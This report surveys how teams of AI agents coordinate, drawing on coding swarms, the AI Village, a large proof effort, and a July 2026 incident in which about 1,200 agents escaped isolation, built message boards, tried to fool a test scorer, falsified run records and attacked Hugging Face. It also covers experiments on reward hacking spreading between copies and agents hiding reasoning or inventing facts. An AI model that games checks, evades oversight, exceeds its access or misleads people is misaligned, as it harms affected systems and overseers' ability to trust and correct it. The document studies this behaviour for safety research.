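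Anthropic suggests that a successful truce depends partly on whether a model considers what other agents are trying to do and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating. A truce also depends on whether a model recognises when to stop and ask a human, even though developers want agents that overcome obstacles by themselves. More broadly, Anthropic argues that models understand in the abstract that other agents have their own interests, but tend not to act on this unless prompted.

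In several episodes, the copies of Mythos 5 settled the matter themselves with a tournament. They agreed to compare how well the program performed in each language and keep the winner. In one episode, the Rust copy proposed the contest, expecting Rust to win. Its private reasoning included a warning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", that is, not to appear to choose the measure that suited it. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript copies gracefully gave up the program and their instructions.

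The three copies coordinated impressively, inventing a procedure, following it, and accepting the result without anyone to enforce it. *The Agents Called a Truce* describes the outcome as a failure for the users, because the agents dropped two of the three original requests under an agreement that only they had made. This matters for arguments about takeover, which depend on copies putting their own agreements above human instructions.

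But the copies in the tournament did not share a common aim. They were deciding which of three human requests to carry out, and they had no goal of their own that conflicted with all three. The Rust copy supported the contest because it expected to win, and it hid its reasoning from the others. If all three copies had shared one goal, it would have had no reason to hide this.

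## Agent teams that ran for days or months

Anthropic gave its groups of Claude copies four hours to settle a conflict and twelve hours to build a game, then recorded the results. Developers who want a finished product instead change the scaffold and try again when a team of agents fails, so their accounts of long projects show what people had to add before large teams could work. Most of these accounts come from companies that sell agents, and these companies have more reason to report successes than failures.

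### Twenty agents with the output of three

Cursor makes a programming tool built around AI agents. In January 2026, Cursor engineer Wilson Lin described the company's attempts to have agents complete software projects that take human teams months, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*.

At first, all the agents had equal status. A shared file listed who was doing what. To claim a task, an agent had to lock the file so that no other agent could change it, write down its claim, and release the lock. Agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them, and some edited the file without locking it. Even when the locks worked, the agents spent most of their time waiting, and twenty of them got about as much done as two or three.

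Cursor then removed the locks. Agents could read the file at any time, and the software rejected an edit only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents became cautious. They made small, safe changes, and none took on the hard problems or made sure the whole program worked. The team stayed busy for long periods without making progress. Better communication would probably not have been enough to fix this, because the agents could already see what the others were doing.

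Cursor's successful approach divided the agents into planners and workers. Planners explored the code, created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker finished one task without talking to other workers. At the end of a cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started afresh. Cursor also tried an "integrator" that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but removed it because work piled up there.

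Hundreds of agents organised in this way spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch. They wrote over a million lines of code, but the programmer Simon Willison noted that the published browser at first failed its own automated tests and lacked build instructions. Cursor later fixed both problems. In July, Lin wrote that the browser had succeeded as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software". In another project, agents took over three weeks to convert part of Cursor's own product from one programming framework to another. The result passed the company's automated checks but still needed careful human review.

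### Sixteen copies and one bug

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* used a much simpler scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, which translates code written in the programming language C into instructions a processor can run. The goal was to compile the Linux kernel, the central part of that operating system.

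The team had no orchestrator, and its members could not message one another. Whenever a copy finished a job, a new session started with an empty context and looked for another. To claim a job, a copy created a small text file named after the job, which served as a lock. If two copies claimed the same job, the version control software, which tracks changes to the code, made the second one choose something else. Locks worked for Carlini after failing at Cursor, perhaps because a copy that found a job taken could start on a different one, whereas Cursor's agents had to queue for a single file.

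For most of the project, the copies had plenty of different jobs to do, because each could work on a different failing test from a large collection. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each copy tried to compile a different small open-source program.

The Linux kernel was harder to divide among the copies because it either worked as a whole or failed. Every copy ran into the same bug, fixed it, and then overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen copies were no more useful than one. They had the same goal and knew how to fix the bug, but nothing in the task gave them different places to start.

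Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler that already handled the kernel correctly. A new test program compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, Claude's compiler had handled the selected files correctly. If it failed, the copy could compile more of the files with GCC until it found the one causing the problem.

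Suppose the kernel had 1,000 files and Claude's compiler got three of them wrong. A kernel compiled entirely with Claude's compiler would always fail. If a copy used it on only 100 random files, the selection would include none of the three bad files about 73% of the time (0.9³). When the kernel failed, only one bad file would be responsible about 90% of the time. The copies would draw different selections, so they would tend to find different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those required another method.

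The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler, about 100,000 lines long, could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor. It also compiled several large programs and the computer game *Doom*. But it relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own versions of two supporting tools were still buggy. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all its optimisations switched off. Willison (2026) reported that Chris Lattner, who has built widely used compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

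By the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of the remaining flaws, with little success. He thought the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what Opus could do. Earlier models had done worse at the same task. Opus 4.5, for instance, could write a compiler that passed large test suites but not one that could compile any big project. The better model therefore explains part of the improvement, and it is hard to say how much the team contributed without comparing it to a single copy working on the same budget.

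### The same copies with a better scaffold

Cursor later made a more direct comparison. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026), Lin described a test that ran the same models in Cursor's old and new scaffolds for the same length of time. The agents had to recreate SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the internet, the original code or the tests Cursor would use to grade the result.

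Some teams used a strong model for planning and a cheaper one for the work, while others used copies of a single model for both. One of the single-model teams ran on Grok 4.5, and the difference between the two scaffolds was very large.

| Grok 4.5 team | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | under 2 hours (Cursor stopped it) | 4 hours |
| Conflicts between changes | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
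| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Main components of the program | 54 | 9 |

The old team saved changes about 70 times as fast as the new one, but much of its work was wasted. It had over 70,000 conflicts from about 68,000 saved changes, and 1,173 agents had edited the worst file. Its program contained three separate packages for SQL, the language used to query the database, because planners had duplicated one another's work. The new team's program passed 80% of the hidden tests within four hours and eventually passed them all.

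The agents in both teams had the same weights and the same overall task, but the old team had far more conflicts. This suggests that identical weights are not enough to make copies act as one. Conflicts between copies also don't seem inevitable, because a better scaffold removed nearly all of them.

Cursor made many changes at once, so the results do not show which mattered most. The company built a new version control system because existing tools could not keep up with hundreds of agents. Planners had to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no question was decided in more than one part of the project. They recorded these decisions in shared documents, and if two planners contradicted each other, another agent reconciled the documents.

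The new scaffold also assigned conflicts between workers to a neutral agent. In January, Lin had thought that workers could resolve these conflicts themselves, but by July the company had found that they usually overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own. When a file grew too large, the system blocked further changes until an agent had split it up.

Several agents reviewed the work: some saw everything a worker had done, some saw only the result, and some ran on a different model. No type of reviewer caught everything, but they made different mistakes, so they did better together. This fits the earlier point that copies are poor at checking each other when they make the same mistakes.

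Poor coordination wasted a great deal of work but did not always prevent success. A team with Claude Fable 5 as planner eventually passed every test with the old scaffold too, but its database program had 64,305 lines, compared with 9,908 with the new scaffold. Cursor reported no result for a single agent, so the experiment cannot show whether a team was necessary.

### Agents with summaries for memories

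Cursor's workers and Carlini's copies could start with an empty context because the code and notes recorded most of what they needed. In the AI Village, a public experiment by the charity AI Digest, the same agents have kept working for months. They share a group chat, and each has its own computer. Since April 2025, they have pursued goals such as raising money for charity, organising an event and selling merchandise. Most of them run on different models, so the experiment is better evidence of what happens to an agent's knowledge over a long period than of how copies cooperate.

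Months of work will not fit in an agent's context, so agents in the AI Village keep a written memory, as Adam Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works*. After about 40 actions, such as clicks or messages, an agent writes down what to remember. The software adds this to the agent's existing memory, and a new session begins with the memory and recent events in the prompt. When the memory grows too long, the agent has to condense it.

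This is in effect a handoff from an agent to itself. The writer and reader have the same weights and goal, and the writer can predict the reader's habits from its own. Agents still lose important information this way, so identical weights are not enough for perfect communication. Binksmith reports that an agent sometimes stops recording that it has a Twitter account and never posts there again.

Distortion can be worse than forgetting, because the agent has no reason to suspect anything is wrong. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, describes how repeated summarizing keeps conclusions but drops the doubts and reasoning attached to them. Suppose an agent checks ten links on a website, finds that two won't load, and guesses that its browser is at fault. It might write "links checked, two failed,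 probably my browser", and later shorten this to "links checked". An agent that reads the shorter note will believe that all ten links work.

In an early project to organise an event, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a budget, a phone and a list of 93 contacts. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* explains that other agents tended to accept such claims and write them into their own memories as facts. Shoshannah Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, estimates that the contact list alone wasted more than eight hours. The agents struggled to find a venue, and the organisers eventually told them to just choose a park.

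Another false memory became more exaggerated over time. The agents had built a website that helped people find out which welfare benefits they could claim, and wrote to charities about it. Heifer International, a charity that works on hunger and poverty, sent a polite rejection, which may have been automatic. The agents treated the reply as evidence that the website was useful and made a note in memory to mention this in future emails. Kozobarich found that by the end of the campaign, the agents were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the website to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

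Claude agents made the wildest claims, but Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful emails, according to AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*. A team of copies of a single Claude model might have had no such exception.

Once a false memory has spread, people may find it hard to correct. On another occasion, the agents spent a day looking for a document that did not exist. When humans told them so, they took this as an attempt to make them doubt their own experience. Their records showed that they had all discussed and searched for the document, and they treated this as evidence that it was real.

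Agents can also duplicate work even when their memories are accurate. In May 2026, a Claude Opus 4.7 agent sent other agents the same feedback twice, although its memory contained a rule to check for repeated messages first. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) reports that the agent concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". Another agent responded by writing a program that made it fill in a short form before sending a message. The agents have also written guides and lists of lessons for one another, but Kozobarich found that they seldom went back to them and later learned the same lessons again.

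Sharing information sometimes helped. In a competition to win as many computer games as possible, agents announced which ones they were beating, and others improved their scores by switching to the same games. But Tekofsky says that in a few trials, a single agent pursuing one of the Village's goals typically did about as well as the whole group. The trials were informal and mostly tested 2025 models working through a mouse and screen, which slowed them down a great deal. Even so, there was no sign in these trials that months of working together had made the group more effective.

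### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The largest team of agents to have solved a major problem worked for less than four days. In September 2026, the agents, running on an unreleased OpenAI model, proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In their proof, the fluid starts at rest with a smooth force acting on it, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether such a breakdown was possible, and the question was one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each.

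OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes agents that OpenAI divided into groups. The agents cooperated within their own group but could not send messages to other groups. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, while others tried to prove that it can break down. OpenAI's staff also encouraged the groups to explore different approaches, so much of the search took place in parallel. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once.

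OpenAI shared some findings between the groups. About 100 agents had spent 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without viscosity, or internal friction. The company then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this result. Later, OpenAI staff used Codex, its programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. The successful group received such guidance, so it built on other agents' findings.

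It is less clear how closely the 10,000 agents worked together. While solving the problem, they sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. At the rate Epoch AI uses for human thought, that is like a person sending about five messages in a working day. There are also about 50 million possible pairs of agents, so most pairs cannot have exchanged a message directly. Still, a few messages could have reached every agent, and one good idea might have changed the whole search.

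These figures suggest that the agents mostly thought separately and communicated occasionally, but the number of messages is a poor guide to their importance. OpenAI's account does not explain how the agents divided the work or how many contributed to the final argument. It also gives no result for a single agent or for 10,000 agents that could not communicate. The project therefore shows that a very large group of agents can solve an extremely hard problem, but not how much communication helped them.

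Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents' proof also relied heavily on earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The two had shown how to build a breakdown by combining infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow, but had not managed to keep the applied force smooth. OpenAI's agents solved that remaining problem. The agents took about 88 hours, and an OpenAI researcher estimated that the computing cost several million dollars. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours converting the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

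### What the successful projects had in common

In the most successful projects, agents could make progress on one part without constantly consulting those working on the others. This sometimes depended on how people presented the task. When the task was to compile the kernel, all 16 copies kept working on the same bug until Carlini introduced GCC, which let them work on different files. The kernel had not changed, so the earlier failure reflected the test as much as the copies.

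The projects also had an automatic way to check results. Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and other feedback because he expected Claude to solve whatever problem the tests set, even if it was the wrong one. At Cursor and OpenAI, the automatic checks mainly gave people a reason to trust the results, rather than guiding the agents directly. Cursor hid its database tests from the agents during the work, so they had to rely on the manual, reviewers and ordinary compiler checks. OpenAI's agents had already found their proof when the check in Lean began. No comparable check could stop the Village agents from exaggerating a charity's interest in their website, or measure whether the games made by Anthropic's groups were fun to play.

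People also supplied much of the structure. Cursor's engineers replaced a team of equals with planners and workers, then spent months finding out where that arrangement failed. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, divided the agents into groups, and decided when to pass ideas between them. Even Carlini, who used no orchestrator, wrote the rules for claiming jobs and found the way past the kernel bug. The copies might have found similar solutions with more time, but their developers had no reason to leave them stuck. A better test is what agents do when nobody has arranged for them to work together. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes one such case from July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents built their own hierarchy.

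## The 1,200 agents that organised themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once, each with its own task and supposedly cut off from the internet and the other agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had arranged for these agents to cooperate, so they had to decide for themselves who would do what.

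The fullest account of their cooperation is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and transcripts, including the reasoning agents wrote down before acting. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

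About 95% of the agents ran on one unreleased research model, so the group was close to being a set of copies. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. OpenAI says it trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, so other models might not behave the same way.

### A test that some agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to break in and retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag, as proof. In some tasks, the flaw does not make this possible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

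An agent with an impossible task and a large budget had plenty of time to look for ways to cheat. While looking, some agents noticed traces of others on an internal service they all used. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the others unless it was already trying to cheat. The 1,200 are therefore not a random sample of the tens of thousands.

Agents running the research model had already been leaving one another notes since May, during training. An earlier message board vanished on 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the service after a security problem, so the agents that started work the next day had to set up a new one.

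### From a request for help to an attack

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas on a new message board. It did not know that other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages on the new board. Many expressed excitement at finding other agents.

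Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without breaking in, and they could have submitted it and passed. But their instructions warned that other approaches would fail, and they had read the paper that describes the test. They concluded that the scorer would check the record of each run and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Most of what the agents did together over the next few days was an attempt to get round this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

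The agents tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier ones, interfere with the scorer, and alter the records of their own runs. On the board, they called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because they thought the scorer would find the flag in its record and fail it.

Some agents hoped to find information about the scorer on Hugging Face. On 10 July, one of them found working login credentials for the site and posted them. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract private data from Hugging Face's servers. After another agent repeated this and shared the method, hundreds left their other projects to join in. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on the servers and soon became one of the attack's main coordinators.

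METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. The share taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% in less than a day. Agents that arrived during the attack joined it very quickly, and the total reached about 700.

At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but thinks some outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. By then, the agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 60 each.

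### Why agents joined, and what some gave up

METR used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other runs. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. If they are roughly right, most of the agents joined because the attack might solve their own problem, which hundreds of others happened to share.

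This helps to explain why these copies cooperated so much better than Anthropic's three copies of Claude, whose assignments were incompatible. A trick that fooled the scorer for one of these agents would probably work for all of them, so even agents that cared only about their own tasks had good reason to work together.

Some agents took risks that could only benefit others. In one kind of experiment, an agent shut down the program it was supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If this failed, the agent could not recover the original and would almost certainly fail its own task. One volunteer received a message approving such an experiment only if it accepted "permadeath". Other agents submitted their work early to get the board information about what the scorer did next, though they would no longer be running when it arrived.

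The agents often gave up less in these sacrifices than their language suggests. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and many of the volunteers thought they were poisoned and would fail anyway. One agent with a very large budget hesitated to give up its chance, then decided that the value of its own result was "maybe already near zero". Another agreed to an experiment but tried to put it off for two hours, until a third agent pressed it to keep its promise because the result would "save hundreds".

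Agents also considered their own interests. The agent that first proposed collecting information from the scorer after submission prepared to do this itself, but removed its device minutes before submitting because it decided the small benefit didn't justify the risk to its own score.

Still, METR noticed no free-riding, in which agents leave the useful work to others and take the results. Agents shared most of their discoveries without asking for anything in return. The copies of o3 that Yadav and colleagues studied often withheld information, so copies of one model do not always behave alike in this respect. The training in collaboration may explain the difference, but the two groups were also in very different situations.

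Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. One refused to take part and others limited what they did, but such doubts rarely had much effect. METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none did.

### Delegation without a chain of command

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. It chose a similar name, and PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes so that the new agent could take over the research. The new agent read that PHASEONE10841 had already inspected a certain piece of code, and decided not to inspect it again. A good handoff like this would have saved the hotel's booking system. It may have helped that the two agents had the same task as well as the same weights, so the sender knew what the recipient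 would need.

The newcomer became the leading organiser. It decided to build a way to delegate work instead of doing everything itself, and it sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. While it was active, it accounted for about 10% of all assignments on the board, though its share fell from around 20% at the start to 5% by 11 July. Recipients often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that could be traced back to the newcomer.

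But 21 of the 30 had not, and about 90% of assignments came from other agents. When attention shifted to Hugging Face, different coordinators took charge, and the leading organiser sent only some of the assignments. It could not make other agents accept work, because it controlled neither their budgets nor their instructions. There was a hierarchy, but it was loose and had little in common with the centrally directed firm that Dwarkesh Patel imagined.

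The agents also needed conventions, since the board started as a single long list that became increasingly unwieldy. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox where others could leave it messages and announced this on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. A few minutes after that, it tried to leave a reply in another agent's mailbox, but that agent did not have one.

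The convention caught on about eight hours after the second invention, when an agent created a mailbox that another agent deliberately copied within minutes. By the end of 13 July, METR could identify more than 19,000 messages that used mailboxes.

Identical weights probably made two agents more likely to both think of mailboxes, just as they led 18 copies of Claude to choose the same branch name. But an agent could not know from its weights whether another agent had thought of the idea yet. Even a good convention was useless until other agents had seen it and started to follow it.

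The agents developed a small vocabulary on the board for managing shared files and equipment. An "owner" was responsible for something, a HOLD asked others to leave it alone, and a VETO stopped a proposed action. In one team, a file belonging to agent B disappeared, and B did not respond. Its teammate D had a backup but hesitated to use it, because only B was supposed to write there. D looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. When B returned, it thanked D and let D stay in charge.

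One agent asked for permission to email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed this on ethical grounds, because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected appears to have been the one that found the Hugging Face credentials.

### Duplicated work, ignored holds and false alarms

The leading organiser thought it could coordinate a broad coalition, but complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts". It tried to reduce these by telling agents which part of a problem to take and which parts to avoid. METR does not estimate how much work agents duplicated, though there are other signs of duplication. The agents adopted one agent's method for altering the record of a command, but at least three others seem to have found a way to do this earlier. It is unclear why their methods did not spread, but two of the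 three do not seem to have posted easy instructions, and the third stopped running seconds after it succeeded.

Agents did not always respect one another's holds. One noted that many others were violating a hold and had probably overloaded a queue, but it kept observing the hold. Another put a hold on some shared code and later found that somebody had changed the code, so its planned job would run the wrong version. It suspected recklessness or malice and hurried to reverse the change. Anthropic's three copies had jumped to a similar conclusion when their work disappeared.

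The veto system could also fail to give agents a real chance to object. One agent proposed something risky and said it would go ahead unless another agent objected, but it allowed only about 40 seconds. Agents saw new messages only when they read the board, and most were busy with other work. Nobody replied in time, and the agent treated the silence as consent.

Mistaken identity also caused trouble, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Other agents worried that someone might do this on purpose. Some of them began to sign their messages cryptographically, which let readers check that a message came from the agent that had first claimed the name. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published the keys needed for these checks and had sent 429 signed messages.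 However, at least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Agents often raised false alarms while trying to learn about the scorer. They set up devices to alert the board when the scorer ran, then triggered them by accident during their own tests and had to apologise. Agents also tried to predict when their machines would next restart, since a restart might load an easier target. One called on others to prepare for a wave of restarts on very little evidence, and others soon showed that it was wrong. Later, another agent made a similar forecast and persuaded some agents to hurry their plans, but no wave came at the predicted time.

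Sending files was also unreliable, because agents had to split most of them into many small pieces. METR identified 5,855 files on the board and could reconstruct 4,489. The other 1,366, or 23%, were incomplete or corrupted. The agents' own failure rate could have been lower, because senders may have abandoned some of these transfers, or the investigators' software may have failed to reassemble some of the files.

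METR found these breakdowns by looking for interesting cases, so they do not show how often a hold or a handoff failed. It concluded that some conventions worked better than others, but agents followed them sensibly in many cases.

### How much the organisation achieved

The agents found no general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. Many of them stopped without warning on 12 July, so they might have done better with more time. METR did not closely examine the agents' final submissions, and some may have passed by using the flag after all.

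The agents did achieve several things that METR thinks even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have managed alone. The clearest example is what they learned about the scorer. An agent stops running once it submits its work, so it can't observe what happens next, but others can if it leaves behind something that informs them. After many failed attempts, one volunteer, with technical help from about half a dozen agents, revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

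The agents also learned to falsify the record of which command had run. About 7% of the transcripts contain such alterations, though all those METR found were small and obvious tests.

The attack on Hugging Face succeeded, but as far as METR could tell, it brought the agents no closer to their goal. OpenAI calculated that agents took under 13 hours to go from running commands on a single part of the company's systems to having administrator-level control of several parts. The leading organiser assigned agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in the test. They found none, and the organiser seemed to stop pursuing the idea.

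METR writes that it is difficult to determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much merely distracted them. There was no comparison group of similar agents without a board. Sharing information gave every agent a working answer within hours, but it also spread a false belief about the scorer that made the answer seem useless. An agent working alone might have reached the same conclusion, since the instructions and the paper both suggested it. But an agent that submitted the flag and passed could not come back to tell the others, so the group had no easy way to discover its mistake.

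METR's record of the activity is incomplete. It believes that it saw a little over 90% of the activity on the main board, but many transcripts have gaps, and agents also communicated elsewhere. Three investigators could not read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR worries that these agents' summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the activity was. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of motives and teamwork.

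Other agents have created their own ways to communicate. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research, describes 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were supposed to be retrieving information from the web. Anderson notes that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs, so this behaviour is not limited to one company's models.

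Agents can even benefit from the work of others that have already stopped, without exchanging any messages with them. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of a system the earlier agents had broken into.

### Copying a cheat

One agent in the July incident reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but added "task impossible, peers doing it". It is hard to say how much such imitation mattered, because the agents also had similar tasks, similar beliefs and the same news from the board. An experiment could isolate the effect of imitation by changing only what an agent sees its peers do.

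Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this in 17 experiments, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. "Reward hacking" means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Most of them ran on one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the experiments largely tested copies of the same model.

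Each agent had to write a program and could check it against some visible tests. One of these tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions forbade code written to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test, for instance by having it return the wrong answer for that one input.

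When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A problem that tempted one team member to cheat may have tempted the others too, so these agents' exposure to cheating was not random. In later experiments, Vaid therefore chose what to put in the record.

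| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

*All figures are shares of agents that cheated.*

The effect of a single example is large for all three models. But Luna cheated 44% of the time even without one, compared with 7% for agents working alone in the first experiment. Vaid traced most of this difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and did not receive it. The first cheats therefore had little to do with being in a team, and imitation explains only the rise from 44% to 96%, not the full rise from 7%.

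Accepting a cheat seems to suggest to other agents that cheating is allowed and to show them how to do it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents also saw one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so permission matters. But many agents copied cheats that they knew had failed. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw these results cheated anyway.

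Agents also copied cheats written by other agents more often (48 of 84 cases) than cheats written by the experimenters (11 of 84). Perhaps another copy's way of solving a problem is closer to an agent's own, or perhaps the agents' cheats were better.

### Cheating in networks of 256

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far a cheat could spread. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, but not whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code.

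On the first problem, cheating spread outwards from the planted agent. When the honest agents kept quiet, the share of cheaters reached 30% within four rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating could spread this way without any agent seeing the whole network or knowing of a plan.

The spread was not inevitable, however. In about a third of the runs, the agents worked on a second problem, and all 3,055 of them followed the rule. On the first problem, warnings from the honest agents kept cheating down to 12%. In smaller teams, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a record with one unlabelled cheat, but only 12 did with one warning and 2 with two warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning.

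Not every model followed its peers. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, but mentions another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. How readily copies imitate one another evidently depends on the model and the situation.

### Whether imitation can replace a plan

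Imitation can make a rare behaviour common throughout a group. Suppose a copy working alone cheats 1% of the time, and any copy that sees a cheat repeats it. If 256 copies share one record, the chance that at least one cheats unprompted is 1 − 0.99^256, so about 92% of such groups would end up cheating, even though single agents would cheat in only 1% of test runs. Real copies do not all imitate what they see, as the networks showed, but the calculation shows how a group can act together even if its members had no common intention at the start.

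The resulting unity mostly disappears once the copies can no longer see the example. Vaid gave agents a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, little or no difference. The weights had not changed, so the habit depended on the context.

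Copies can also react to the same example in opposite ways. The technology site tbreak reports on a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. After one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, fake solutions spread through a shared library to the remaining problems in 27 minutes. Another group of agents examined the fakes, warned their peers, refused to continue working and filed complaints, though no human had told them about the cheating. METR found no such group in the July incident, perhaps because agents that disapproved of cheating seldom came across the board.

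Even when all the copies follow an example, they do the same thing, and most large projects require them to do different things. Imitation probably helped bring hundreds of agents to Hugging Face so quickly, but they still needed coordinators to assign them to separate parts of the attack. Imitation also gave them no way to tell whether the target was worth the effort. Many had dropped other work on the scorer to join an attack that, as far as METR could tell, taught them nothing useful about the scorer.

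## Whether the failures will last

The agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves far better than most earlier teams, though they still repeated work and ignored one another's requests. If better models explain the improvement, today's failures are a poor guide to how well the more capable AI systems in arguments about takeover would coordinate. But the agents' unusual task and their training, which rewarded collaboration, may also explain it.

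### The cases compared

In the table, "dependence" means how much each agent needed from the others to do its own part.

| Case | Models | Identical? | Who set the structure | Dependence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues' frameworks | 2023 to early 2025 | Yes | Programmers | Mostly high | Teams failed 41% to 86.7% of tasks |
| Kim and colleagues, finance | 2025 | Yes | Researchers | Low | Teams far ahead of a single agent |
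| Kim and colleagues, Minecraft | 2025 | Yes | Researchers | High | Teams far behind a single agent |
| Sun and colleagues' puzzle pairs | GPT-4o mini to DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Yes | The agents | High | Average loss of 28%, but under 10% for the best models |
| Yadav and colleagues' information exchange | 2025 | Yes | Researchers | High | 6% to 79% of the best possible result |
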